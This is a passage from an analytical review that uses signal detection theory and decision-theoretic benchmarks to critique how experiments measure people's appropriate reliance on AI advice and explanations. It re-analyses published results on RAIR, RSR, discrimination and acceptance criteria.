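| Influential parts | 33.1% | 83.7% | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Similar pictures | 49.0% | 79.3% | 0.79 | 0.42 |
| Both | 50.4% | 72.7% | 0.61 | 0.30 |

Similar pictures raised RAIR by 8 points and lowered RSR by 9.5. Casolin and colleagues discuss these as two findings, one encouraging and one worrying. A simpler explanation, based on the criterion column, is that the pictures made people readier to adopt the AI's answers, right or wrong, and there is no sign that they improved discrimination. Marking the influential parts lowered both scores, so people followed right advice less often and wrong advice more often.

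The differences between single groups are uncertain. The significant results come from comparisons that pool the two groups shown similar pictures, and these comparisons were chosen after the data were collected. The pooled groups had a significantly lower RSR than the group with no explanation. Their RAIR was significantly higher than that of the group shown only influential parts, but Casolin and colleagues report no significant difference in RAIR between the pooled groups and the group with no explanation.

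In a second part of the experiment, participants guessed which species the AI had named, using only the explanation. When the AI was wrong and the explanation was of good quality, the share of correct guesses was about 34 points higher among people who saw similar pictures than among people who saw only the influential parts. So the pictures made the AI's mistakes more predictable but did not make people better at rejecting them.

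### Objections to the scores

The most obvious drawback of these scores is that they exclude every case in which the person and the AI agree at first. Schemmer and colleagues defend this by arguing that nobody can tell whether the person in such a case relied on the AI or on herself. They also see an ethical difference between an AI that leads someone into an error and one that repeats an error she had already made.

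For oversight, though, the evaluator accepts a wrong verdict in both cases. In the hotel review example, the woman accepts 55 wrong verdicts, 40 of which match her own first answers. RSR covers only the other 15. Neither score would change if an explanation helped her notice a shared mistake or made her more sure of it. Reporting H and F for the final answers alongside the two scores fills this gap.

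Both scores are also subject to the anchoring problem of the sequential design, which Schemmer and colleagues suspect contributed to the low RAIR in their experiment. Bo and colleagues defend asking for a first answer, arguing that paid online participants have little reason to engage with a problem unless they must answer it, so showing the advice immediately can inflate measured overreliance. They have in mind a student who tries a question before consulting a chatbot, and the scores suit workflows like this, where people commit to an answer before seeing the advice.

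A harder problem is that each person's skill affects which questions count toward each score. RAIR covers questions the person first answered wrong, which tend to be hard for that person, and RSR covers those first answered right. An expert's RAIR is therefore based on the few questions that even an expert gets wrong. If it is lower than a novice's, harder questions may be the reason. Random assignment largely avoids this problem in comparisons between explanations, since people give their first answers before seeing them, but not in comparisons between experts and novices.

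Skill also affects how much each person counts toward the pooled RAIR. Casolin and colleagues imagine two people who each answer two questions on which the AI is right. Each gets one wrong at first. The first person ignores the AI's advice and the second follows it, so the pooled RAIR is 1/2. If the second person had got both wrong and followed the advice both times, the pooled RAIR would be 2/3, although the first person's own RAIR would still be 0% and the second's 100%.

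Their remedy is to score each person separately and average the results. Some people then have no relevant cases, which gives 0/0, and Casolin and colleagues set these scores to 50% by convention. This pulls down a typical RSR of nearly 90%. The individual scores are also crude because, with five wrong AI answers and first answers that are right about 60% of the time, a person's RSR is based on roughly three cases.

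Questions with more than two options need further rules, because the person and the AI can both be wrong and still disagree. Schemmer and colleagues count cases of wrong advice only when the person's first answer was right. Bo and colleagues also count cases where the person started with a different wrong answer, and they treat a switch from one wrong answer to another as overreliance. Their participants' first answers were right only 36% of the time, so this choice matters a lot. Both papers call the resulting score relative self-reliance.

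Scoring numerical estimates requires further choices. In the bean-counting task, Bo and colleagues called advice good if it was closer to the truth than the person's own estimate. They also had to decide how far someone must move towards the advice to count as relying on it. People relied on the advice in 79.7% of trials if any noticeable movement counts, 60.7% if they must move more than halfway, and 32.7% if they must adopt the advice almost completely. Bo and colleagues sensibly report the scores at several thresholds.

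### A test with a lopsided AI

von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, ran an experiment that puts the scores under some strain. They asked 46 people in the UK to decide from a list of symptoms whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. Everyone worked with two AIs. The researchers had trained one on equal numbers of patients with each disease and the other mostly on patients with dengue, so that it diagnosed dengue too often. They chose 60 patients for each AI so that both were right exactly half the time.

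| AI | RAIR | RSR | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Balanced training data | 55% | 58% | 113% |
| Mostly dengue | 12% | 75% | 87% |

Judged by RSR alone, people did better with the lopsided AI, because they more often kept a right answer when the advice was wrong. Von Felten and colleagues suggest that some participants had noticed its bias and stopped relying on it. General distrust would explain a high RSR and a low RAIR, but not why the two add up to less than 100%. Participants whose first answer was right gave it up in 25% of the cases where this AI was wrong, while those whose first answer was wrong adopted the AI's answer in only 12% of the cases where it was right.

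The two percentages are not enough to conclude that participants preferred the AI's errors, because they come from different patients, those participants had diagnosed correctly and those they had not. With three possible diseases, some of the 25% may also have switched to the third disease instead of the AI's choice. The researchers had described dengue as very rare, so participants may have refused to believe the AI even when it diagnosed dengue correctly. But most of its wrong diagnoses were presumably dengue too, and we would expect participants to have resisted those just as firmly. Separate scores for each disease might settle the question, but the published averages don't.

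von Felten and colleagues also sort participants into types, using 33% as the chance level for each score. Anyone above 33% on both counts as "collaborative". Yet someone who follows 40% of all advice, right or wrong, has an RAIR of 40% and an RSR of 60%, and would earn that label with no discrimination at all. Casolin and colleagues use 50% as their neutral point, which has the same flaw. Chance performance is a line, RAIR + RSR = 100%, and no fixed cut-off on each score can stand in for it.

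The experiment exposes another weakness in these scores, which rely on the first answer to show what someone would think without the AI. As people worked with the lopsided AI, their first answers drifted towards dengue, before they had seen its advice on the patient in question. After dozens of trials with feedback from the AI's advice, their first answers were no longer independent of it.

### One phrase, many quantities

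Raees and Papangelis sort the 22 experiments in their review by what the researchers meant by appropriate reliance. Ten measured only whether people ended up following right advice and rejecting wrong advice. Another ten used the approach of Schemmer and colleagues. The other two measured how far the AI dominated people's decisions, for better or worse. When someone switches from a wrong answer to the AI's right one, Schemmer and colleagues call it correct AI reliance, but researchers using the dominance approach call it "beneficial over-reliance".

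The formulas differ as well. The table applies several of them to the woman judging hotel reviews, before and after the explanation that made her readier to switch but left her d′ within the disagreement cases at 0.42:

| Quantity | No explanation | With explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RAIR | 40% | 60% |
| RSR | 75% | 57% |
| Accuracy of all final answers | 60.5% | 59% |
| Accuracy of final answers after initial disagreement | 61% | 58% |
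| Overreliance, as a share of all wrong advice | 55% | 66% |
| Overreliance, as a share of initial disagreements | 15% | 26% |
| More accurate than both the person alone and the AI alone? | Yes | No |

Schemmer and colleagues reserve the term "appropriate reliance" for the test in the last row, and call RAIR and RSR together "appropriateness of reliance". Neither group in their experiment passed the test. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) reports both scores along with accuracy after initial disagreement. One of the experiments in the review used RAIR without RSR. For the woman in this example, RAIR is the only row that improves.

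Other papers use plain accuracy, as Mishra and colleagues did in the used-car experiment. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026), which tests AI models as substitutes for human participants, scores its appropriate-reliance task by the share of correct labels. Its control condition has no AI prediction, so the comparison combines the effects of the advice and the explanation. A claim that explanations "improve appropriate reliance" can therefore mean that people got better at telling right answers from wrong ones, that they switched to the AI's answer more often, or that the AI they were given was more accurate than they were.

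## When accepting more answers is the right response

An explanation may improve an evaluator's decisions by making her more willing to accept answers, even if she gets no better at telling right ones from wrong ones. If she has been rejecting many right answers from a reliable AI, she should accept more. Whether a shift in her criterion helps or harms depends on how often the AI is right and how harmful each kind of mistake is.

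### The best criterion

Let C_W be the cost of accepting a wrong answer instead of rejecting it, and C_R the cost of rejecting a right answer instead of accepting it. Given the evidence she has, the evaluator should accept an answer when

P(right | evidence) × C_R > P(wrong | evidence) × C_W

By Bayes' rule, the odds that the answer is right are p/(1 − p) multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more often right answers produce such evidence than wrong ones do. She should therefore accept when the likelihood ratio exceeds

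β* = [(1 − p)/p] × (C_W/C_R)

In the equal-width normal model, the likelihood ratio at a distance c from the midpoint between the two curves is e^(d′c). Setting this equal to β* and taking logarithms gives the best criterion:

c* = ln β*/d′

Locke and Robinson (2021), in *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory*, give this formula for perceptual decisions. Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015), in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives*, find the same threshold by calculating the average payoff at every possible threshold and choosing the one with the highest payoff.

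Take the student from the earlier examples, with a d′ of 1 and an AI that is right 80% of the time. If both mistakes cost the same, β* is 0.25 and c* is about −1.39. She should then accept 97% of right answers and 81% of wrong ones, for an accuracy of 81.4%. Accepting everything would give 80%. If accepting a wrong answer costs four times as much as rejecting a right one, β* is 1 and c* is 0. The table shows the results for 1,000 answers, 200 of them wrong, counting each wrongly rejected answer as one unit of cost:

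| Criterion | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Total cost, equal costs | Total cost, wrong acceptances four times as costly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (no explanation) | 248 | 62 | 310 | 496 |
| −0.5 (explanation A) | 128 | 100 | 228 | 528 |
| −1.39 | 24 | 162 | 186 | 672 |
| Accept everything | 0 | 200 | 200 | 800 |

Explanation A, which changed only her criterion, reduces the total harm from errors by about a quarter in one column and increases it in the other. It is worth having as long as a wrong acceptance does less than about three times the harm of a wrong rejection.

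Because the formula for the best criterion divides by d′, the best criterion becomes more extreme as discrimination gets worse. For the barest interface in the used-car experiment, where d′ was 0.31 and the AI was right 75% of the time, the criterion that maximises accuracy is about −3.5, which means accepting almost every verdict. The participants' actual criterion was −0.31, so by this standard they were much too reluctant to agree with the AI.

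But maximising accuracy means treating the two mistakes as equally bad, which is a strange assumption for someone whose job is to catch errors. If the AI were right 95% of the time, the student would maximise her accuracy by accepting more than 99% of its wrong answers. Anyone who wants her to catch more of them must think that accepting a wrong answer is worse than rejecting a right one, and should say roughly how much worse.

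### People adjust too little

People tend to set their criterion between neutral and the best value. Locke and Robinson re-analysed an experiment in which participants earned four times as much for identifying a high tone as for identifying a low one. The best criterion was about −0.4, but the average in the healthy comparison group was −0.13. Lynn and colleagues also note that people do not easily adapt their criterion to payoffs.

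The same reluctance can make a good decision aid less useful. In *Leaving money on the table* (2025), 127 people performed a signal detection task with and without a diagnostic aid. Task difficulty and the aid's reliability varied between groups. Performance with the aid was always below the best possible level, and it fell furthest short when people most needed to follow the aid, which was when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest.

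The study's supplement, *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*, explains the standard of comparison. An ideal user keeps two criteria, a lenient one for when the aid reports a signal and a strict one for when it doesn't. With equal costs, the first is

c₊* = ln[(1 − q)/q]/d′

where q is the probability that a signal is present after the aid reports one. The better the aid, the further apart the two criteria should be.

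Suppose a user has a d′ of 1, signals are present half the time, and the aid is equally reliable with and without a signal. Imagine that she always shifts her criterion by 0.5 towards the aid's judgment, however good the aid is:

| Aid's reliability | Best shift | Her accuracy | Best possible accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 0.4 | 70.5% | 70.6% |
| 85% | 1.7 | 79.0% | 85.5% |
| 96% | 3.2 | 82.8% | 96.0% |

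Her habit is almost ideal with the worst aid but loses her 13 points with the best one. People showed a similar pattern in an earlier experiment with aids of these three reliabilities, *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*. They used the 60% aid with nearly ideal efficiency and the better aids very inefficiently, although only the better aids improved their discrimination.

Greater trust can therefore improve decisions even when it leads people to accept more errors. In *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, people judged whether two photographs showed the same face, with help from a simulated recognition system. The system improved accuracy more for people who said they trusted it than for those who didn't, though exploratory analyses suggested that they also accepted more of its errors. Both groups were still less accurate on average than the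 system alone.

### Two sources of lost payoff

A low score can mean that someone follows the AI too often or too rarely, or follows it in the wrong cases. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) separate these two problems using an idealised decision-maker. She sees the case, a person's own answer and the AI's answer, and chooses between the two answers. She knows how often each answer is right in each kind of case. Reliance is the share of disagreements in which a decision-maker chooses the AI's answer.

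The framework compares four average payoffs:

- The rational baseline, R₀, comes from always following the person or always following the AI, whichever is better.
- The rational benchmark, R, comes from making the best choice in each case.
- The mis-reliant benchmark, Rᵐ, is the best payoff available to someone who must follow the AI exactly as often as the real participants did. She follows it in the cases where its advantage over the person is greatest.
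- The behavioural payoff, B, is what the participants achieved.

The shortfall, R − B, then splits into two parts, each measured against the most that combining the two sources could add:

reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ)/(R − R₀)

discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B)/(R − R₀)

Consider again the woman judging hotel reviews, who disagreed with the AI on 100 of them. The AI was right on 40 of these and she was right on 60. Suppose that 40 of the reviews were detailed, with the AI right on 28, and 60 were vague, with the AI right on 12. The ideal decision-maker follows the AI on the detailed reviews and the woman on the vague ones, and gets 28 + 48 = 76 right. Always following the woman gives 60. The explanation that made her readier to switch has these effects:

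| | No explanation | With explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reliance | 31% | 50% |
| Right answers (B) | 61 | 58 |
| Best possible at that reliance (Rᵐ) | 72.4 | 70 |
| Reliance loss | 23% | 38% |
| Discrimination loss | 71% | 75% |

The ideal reliance is 40%, so she relies on the AI too little without the explanation and too much with it. In both cases, she loses more by following the AI on the wrong reviews than by following it too rarely or too often. With the explanation, the two losses add up to more than 100% because she does worse than if she had kept all her first answers.

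Measuring lost payoff has an advantage over counting departures from ideal reliance because it accounts for how much each departure matters. If the person and the AI are about equally likely to be right, the framework records almost no loss for choosing the less accurate one.

Discrimination loss is not a substitute for d′, however. If the woman followed the AI in every disagreement, she would not be discriminating at all, but her discrimination loss would be zero. Rᵐ would equal B because she would have no choice left about which cases to follow the AI in. An explanation that led people to accept the AI's answer every time could therefore seem to cure poor discrimination. All of the loss would appear as reliance loss, so researchers need to report both losses.

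The ideal decision-maker's reliance is also not always a good target for a real person. The woman's d′ in these disagreements is only 0.42. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the best criterion at that d′ would have her follow the AI in about 16% of the disagreements, which would give about 62 right answers. Raising her reliance to the "appropriate" 40% without improving her discrimination would lower her score from 61 to about 60. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that, in practice, measures aimed at one kind of loss will probably affect the other.

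### Was the extra acceptance in the law exam task a mistake?

Guo and colleagues applied the framework to the law school admission questions from Bansal and colleagues' experiment, in which explanations had raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. Participants relied on the AI more than the ideal decision-maker would have, but this lowered their payoff very little, since the mis-reliant benchmark was close to the rational benchmark in every condition. Most of the lost payoff came from following the AI on the wrong questions. Explanations did not significantly reduce either loss.

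Guo and colleagues therefore recommend explanations that help people recognise when the AI is likely to fail. If over-reliance were the main problem, the remedy would be to make people more sceptical of the AI in general.

I find the result about over-reliance more convincing than the size of the discrimination loss, because the benchmark, an ideal decision-maker, is hard to estimate. She is supposed to know how often the AI is right on questions like the one she faces, but researchers have only the questions in the experiment, and each is different. If they treat the AI's result on each question as its true accuracy on questions like it, their ideal decision-maker in effect has the answer key. There were only 20 law questions, and she would know which 13 the AI had answered correctly. Real participants would fall well short of that however good the explanations were.

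Guo and colleagues call this overfitting and treat the resulting benchmark as an upper bound. For a lower bound, they group similar cases and tell the ideal decision-maker only which group a case belongs to. Having less information can't raise her expected payoff. Using more groups brings the estimate closer to the true benchmark, but it also starts to overfit individual cases again. The researchers therefore form the groups on one part of the data, test them on another, and choose a number of groups that balances closeness to the true benchmark against overfitting. Their main results use the upper bound, but the lower bound led to the same conclusions, including that discrimination loss was the larger part.

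Participants gave no first answers to the law questions, so the analysis has to use a distribution of human answers to each question instead.

The framework also assumes that an explanation gives the ideal decision-maker no new information, because she already knows the case and the AI's answer. This is reasonable when the explanation only highlights words, but one that adds an outside fact, such as a country's population, could improve even her decisions. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points to later work that measures how much each piece of available information adds to a decision. This might be a way to value such explanations.

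### Two other re-analyses

The second experiment Guo and colleagues examined was Lai and Tan's study of fake hotel reviews, in which the AI alone was far more accurate than people alone. Always following the AI would have beaten the participants in almost every condition, and the ideal decision-maker would have done only slightly better. Combining the two could add little, so the experiment was a poor test of whether people and AI can do better together than either alone.

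People who were told the AI's accuracy had about the same reliance loss as people who saw a heatmap of influential words, but a smaller discrimination loss. Guo and colleagues suggest that the accuracy figure helped people recognise when the AI was more likely than they were to be right. It is hard to see how it could, since the figure was the same for every review. Both losses are fractions of a very small potential gain, so a small difference in accuracy can look large.

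In the third experiment, Fogliato and colleagues asked people to predict whether defendants would be re-arrested. Those who made their own prediction before seeing the AI's had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss than those who saw it immediately. The original analysis had found no clear difference in accuracy between the groups. Asking people to predict first may therefore bring them closer to the right amount of reliance on the AI without helping them choose the right cases in which to rely on it.

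### Accepting advice or asking a second person

Researchers can also compare a rise in acceptance with ways of combining judgments that don't require anyone to evaluate the AI's answer. Berger and colleagues tested one, which they call the hybrid confirmation tree. A person and an AI judge the case independently. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. On all ten datasets, this was more accurate than giving the first person the AI's advice, by 4.45 points on average. It required a second person in roughly 20% to 49% of cases.

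Berger and colleagues conclude that advised people discriminate too poorly and also follow the AI too rarely. Their averages suggest that following the AI too rarely accounts for most of the difference between advised people and the tiebreaker. In disagreements, the tiebreaker sided with the AI 71% of the time when it was right and 53% when it was wrong. The tiebreaker therefore discriminated about as well as advised people (d′ of about 0.5 versus 0.4) but was more willing to side with the AI (criterion of −0.3 versus +0.6). The AI was right in most of the disagreements, so siding with it more often improved accuracy. On these averages, adopting the AI's answer in every disagreement would have done about as well as consulting the tiebreaker.

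Their signal detection model shows when advice should beat the tree. Let h be the accuracy of people working alone, and calculate H and F only from disagreements. If people never abandon an answer that the AI shares, then

accuracy with advice = hp + h(1 − p)(1 − F) + (1 − h)pH

The three terms cover cases where the person and the AI are both right, where the person rightly keeps her answer, and where she rightly switches. For the tree, the tiebreaker's accuracy, h, replaces both 1 − F and H. The model assumes that people and the AI err independently, which simplifies the real data.

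For the fake hotel reviews, h is 51% and p is 87%, so the model gives the tree an accuracy of about 69.5%. If an advised person can't tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones at all and follows the AI in a share A of disagreements, her accuracy is 0.51 + 0.36A. This passes 69.5% once she follows the AI in slightly more than half of disagreements. An explanation could therefore raise her accuracy to that level just by making her accept more of the AI's answers.

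On the book reviews in the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, by contrast, people alone were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%, so following the AI indiscriminately can only lower a person's accuracy. I calculate from the model that she would need a d′ of about 2.3 to match the tree, even with the best criterion.

The data on explained advice fit this contrast. The tree was more accurate in 11 of 16 comparisons, about equal in two, and less accurate in three. All three losses came from the fake hotel reviews, where the tiebreakers were barely better than chance. The largest loss, 6 points, was to a version that gave people the AI's verdict and its accuracy without explaining the verdict.

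### Explanations for people who trust the AI too little

If some people accept too few of an AI's answers and others too many, a designer could show persuasive explanations only to the first group. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, tried this with laypeople answering science questions and doctors diagnosing patients from written symptoms. Each participant answered 30 problems, first alone and then after seeing an AI's answer and stated confidence. After learning the correct answer, they rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

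Doctors' trust in the AI strongly predicted how they treated its next piece of advice. When they disagreed with the AI, doctors rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses if their trust was low, compared with 40% when it was higher. They accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower.

One group never saw explanations, another always did, and a third saw them only after rating their trust at 4 or below. The explanations were three or four sentences from a language model supporting the AI's answer. When trust was low, people in the third group rejected 13–31% less of the correct advice than people who saw no explanations, and their final accuracy was 10–19% higher. Most of these improvements were statistically significant. Always showing explanations did not bring similar gains, and it made the doctors less accurate.

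These results support encouraging people who are too sceptical to accept more advice, but they don't show that the explanations improved discrimination. The study's summary measure, "total inappropriate reliance", adds the share of right advice that people reject to the share of wrong advice that they accept. It equals 1 − (H − F), so it has the same weakness as H − F. Suppose a sceptical doctor with a d′ of 1 accepts 32% of right advice and 7% of wrong advice. If she relaxes her criterion until the rates are 50% and 16%, the measure falls from 75% to 66%, although her d′ hasn't changed. She may well make better decisions, but only because her earlier criterion was too strict.

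Participants who received explanations also had to wait 15 seconds before giving a final answer, so the extra time may have contributed. Because the intervention could change people's trust, moments of low trust may not have been comparable across groups.

Srinivasan and Thomason also tested the opposite treatment, showing people reasons why the AI might be wrong when their trust was above 8. People then accepted 10–23% less of its wrong advice. Forcing a 10-second pause when trust was high also reduced over-reliance. Using supporting explanations at low trust and counter-arguments at high trust worked better overall than using either alone. A product would need to measure trust, however, and the researchers could not infer it accurately from people's behaviour alone.

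### When the AI or the costs change

A study can report how costly a wrong acceptance would have to be before a shift towards acceptance did more harm than good:

break-even cost ratio = pΔH/[(1 − p)ΔF]

This ratio is about 3.5 for the change from the barest to the richest interface in the used-car experiment. Someone who considers a wrongly accepted verdict twice as bad as a wrongly rejected one should prefer the richest interface, and someone who considers it five times as bad should prefer the barest. If H and F stayed the same, the ratio would rise to about 10 if the AI's accuracy rose from 75% to 90%, and fall to about 1.2 if accuracy fell to 50%.

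An AI's accuracy can fall without anyone announcing it. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* examines drops of 5 and 10 points that operators have to infer from occasional errors. An evaluator who has learned to accept nearly everything may be slow to respond to such a drop. If the student keeps her criterion at −1.39 while the AI's accuracy drops from 80% to 50%, she will be right only 58% of the time, compared with 69% under a neutral criterion. The consequences of errors can change just as easily, for example when a company that used a tool to draft internal notes starts using it to write instructions for patients.

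Explanation B improved the student's discrimination and reduced both kinds of mistake, so it doesn't carry this risk. As long as her H and F hold steady, it lowers the total cost for any mix of right and wrong answers and any positive costs assigned to the two mistakes.

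## What experiments with people show once the two effects are separated

The entrance-exam experiment by Palod and colleagues compared five ways of presenting an AI's answer, and the published acceptance rates are enough to calculate discrimination and readiness to accept for each. One group saw the bare answer and another saw an argument for it. A third saw the full reasoning trace, which is the text that the model, DeepSeek R1, had generated while working on the problem. A fourth saw a summary of the trace. The fifth saw arguments both for and against the answer, much as an editor sees a reviewer's reasons for accepting and rejecting a paper. The last two columns come from applying the signal detection formulas to the published rates:

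| Shown with the answer | H | F | d′ | c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Argument for it | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | −0.39 |

The table does not support Palod and colleagues' conclusion that only the two-sided arguments improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The full trace has a slightly higher d′, and people who saw it accepted wrong answers no more often than people who saw the bare answer. Palod and colleagues single out the two-sided format because people who saw it accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones, but the same is true of the summary, to a lesser degree. In their figures, all four formats brought false trust below its level for bare answers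 (47.3%), to between 40.9% and 43.9%, although they write that only the two-sided format did.

None of these differences in d′ is large enough to rule out chance. Each rate comes from about 100 verdicts, so the standard error of a difference between two values of d′ is about 0.26. Compared with the bare answer, d′ was 0.42 higher with the full trace (95% interval −0.09 to 0.93) and 0.38 higher with the two-sided arguments (−0.13 to 0.89). These intervals are too narrow because they were calculated as if every verdict were independent. Everyone also judged the same four problems along with four random ones, so half the verdicts on wrong answers in each group concern the same two problems. An 80% chance of detecting a gain of 0.38 would have required nearly 90 people per group instead of 25.

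All four groups that saw explanations have a higher d′ than the group that saw only answers, and none of the intervals extends below about −0.3, so a large loss of discrimination is unlikely for any format. The data can't show that the one-sided arguments and the traces were merely persuasive, or that the two-sided arguments were better than the traces.

The choice between the two-sided arguments and the traces depends more on the goal. Both led to a pooled accuracy of 60.4%. People who saw the two-sided arguments caught 53% of wrong answers, compared with 46% for the traces, but they also rejected more right ones. On these figures, the two-sided arguments are better for someone who mainly wants to catch errors, while the traces would give higher accuracy with an AI that is usually right.

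After each verdict, participants said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. Counts derived from the published percentages show that when people called a trace helpful (113 of 200 cases), they accepted 89% of right answers and 84% of wrong ones. When they didn't, they accepted 53% and 22%. Palod and colleagues take this to mean that the more convincing a trace is, the worse people become at spotting errors. But the ratings came after the verdicts, so people may have called a trace helpful because they had already accepted the answer. People most often gave the helpful rating (83%) to the one-sided argument, which a different model had written after the AI answered.

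### Readier acceptance without better discrimination

Larger experiments give firmer evidence that explanations make people more willing to accept answers. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, 320 people each judged 20 cases, reading a table of facts about a person in each one. Half predicted whether a student had passed a course, and half predicted whether an adult earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right roughly 70% of the time. Some saw only the prediction, and others also saw an explanation that GPT-4o had written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. After each case, participants learned whether their own answer was correct.

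People followed the AI significantly more often with neutral explanations than with the prediction alone (p = 0.03). The persuasive style had a smaller effect that was not significant. With the extreme style, reliance dropped back, perhaps because people found the exaggerated language unconvincing. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.44).

When the researchers split reliance by whether the AI was right, the increase came largely from wrong predictions. Reliance on these rose at least as much as reliance on right ones, even though people were getting feedback. The researchers plotted these rates but didn't tabulate them, so d′ can't be calculated, and they hadn't planned the comparison. The flat accuracy adds little support because, with an AI that is right 70% of the time, a 5-point rise in acceptance of both right and wrong predictions would raise accuracy by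 only 2 points, which this experiment could easily have missed.

Kim and colleagues did publish the split, in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, and they varied two features independently. Some answers came with an explanation, some with links to three sources, some with both and some with neither. Each participant saw one right and one wrong answer of each kind. The last two columns again come from the published rates:

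| Shown with the answer | H | F | d′ | c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | −0.61 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | −0.86 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | −0.55 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | −0.79 |

A negative d′ means that people found the wrong answers more believable than the right ones, as we would expect for questions that most people get wrong. Adding an explanation lowered the criterion by about 0.25, or about three standard errors, whether or not there were sources. It raised d′ by 0.17 without sources and lowered it by 0.05 with them, but both changes are small enough to be noise.

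Kim and colleagues report a highly significant interaction between explanations and the correctness of the AI's answer, but this result is easy to misread because the outcome in that regression is the participant's accuracy. If explanations simply make participants accept more answers, right or wrong, accuracy rises on right answers and falls on wrong ones, which produces an interaction even when discrimination hasn't changed. A test for a change in discrimination has to use agreement with the AI as the outcome. With that outcome, they report a significant interaction with correctness for sources (p = 0.002) but not for explanations.

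Longer explanations seem to have the same one-sided effect. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked people to estimate the probability that a model's answer was right. The questions came from academic and professional exams or trivia quizzes, and the models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o. In the main experiment on length, 179 people saw answers in three forms. The shortest was a single sentence such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]", with a median of 9 words. The other two forms added a reason. Depending on the model, the median length was 24 to 34 words for answers with a short reason and 64 to 115 words for answers with a long one.

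People were more confident in an answer when the explanation was longer, but they were no better at giving higher probabilities to right answers than to wrong ones. The area under the ROC curve was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for single-sentence ones, which correspond to a d′ of about 0.14 and 0.25 under the equal-width normal model. Steyvers and colleagues ran a Bayesian test, in which the data were about four times as likely if length made no difference to how well people told right answers from wrong ones as if it did. This is moderate evidence of no effect, which a non-significant result alone would not provide.

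### Sources, evidence and expressions of doubt

In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, sources, unlike explanations, helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Without an explanation, adding sources raised d′ by 0.49, about three standard errors, and hardly changed the criterion. With an explanation, adding sources raised d′ by 0.27. The sources were links to real, mostly accurate pages, so anyone who followed them had a good chance of finding the answer.

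Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked on a source. People were right 60.1% of the time when they clicked and 49.2% when they didn't. We can't attribute the whole difference to reading the sources, since people who click may be more careful anyway. But 45 participants wrote that they had gone against the AI's answer when it conflicted with the sources. Others wrote that they distrusted answers without any links, which is a poor rule when right and wrong answers are equally likely to have links.

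Self-contradictions in explanations helped people less. People agreed with 69.7% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, only slightly less than the 73.2% they agreed with when there was no explanation. Consistent explanations raised agreement by about 10 points, so a contradiction mostly cancelled the persuasive effect of an explanation.

Another way to make explanations informative is to word them to reflect the model's uncertainty. Steyvers and colleagues measured this uncertainty using the probability the model assigned to its answer. That probability separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an area under the ROC curve of about 0.75 to 0.78, compared with 0.59 to 0.60 for people who read the model's default explanations. The default explanations therefore didn't convey all the information the model had about its likely errors.

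In the experiment on length, the researchers also prompted the models to sound unsure, somewhat sure or sure, regardless of the model's uncertainty. People gave much lower probabilities to answers that began with "I am not sure". Following this wording would have made their judgments noisier, which may be why discrimination was worse in that experiment than with default explanations. Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the judgments for which the wording happened to match the model's uncertainty. In this subset, discrimination was clearly better than with default explanations for all three models. This is a simulation using existing data, so it still needs a test in which people see only matched wording.

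The method also can't expose errors that the model is confident about. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which people saw the probabilities that ChatGPT-5 assigned to each option on law school admission questions. The model often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers. People who saw the probabilities were right 47.0% of the time, compared with 48.5% for people who saw only the model's answer.

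Explanations may do little to help people tell right answers from wrong ones when they can easily look at the evidence themselves. Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), distinguishes an explanation that people find coherent from one that helps them decide. It includes the fact-checking experiment from *Show me the evidence*, which tested whether explanations help people decide when to use an AI's verdict. In the experiment, 208 people saw eight claims, each with an AI's verdict and the AI's certainty as a percentage. Half the verdicts were wrong. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, and another saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, which pointed out where the evidence agreed or conflicted. Everyone could open two evidence documents on the same page with a click.

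| Explanation | Right verdicts used (H) | Wrong verdicts used (F) | d′ | c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% | 0.98 | −0.12 |
| Of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 0.98 | −0.22 |
| Of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 1.03 | −0.05 |

The values of d′, calculated from the published rates, are almost identical. However, only 55% to 57% of people with an explanation opened all the evidence, compared with 83% of people without one, so some apparently used the explanation as a summary. People with explanations told right answers from wrong ones about as well after reading less, although the 95% interval for the effect of the verdict explanations on d′ runs from about −0.3 to 0.3.

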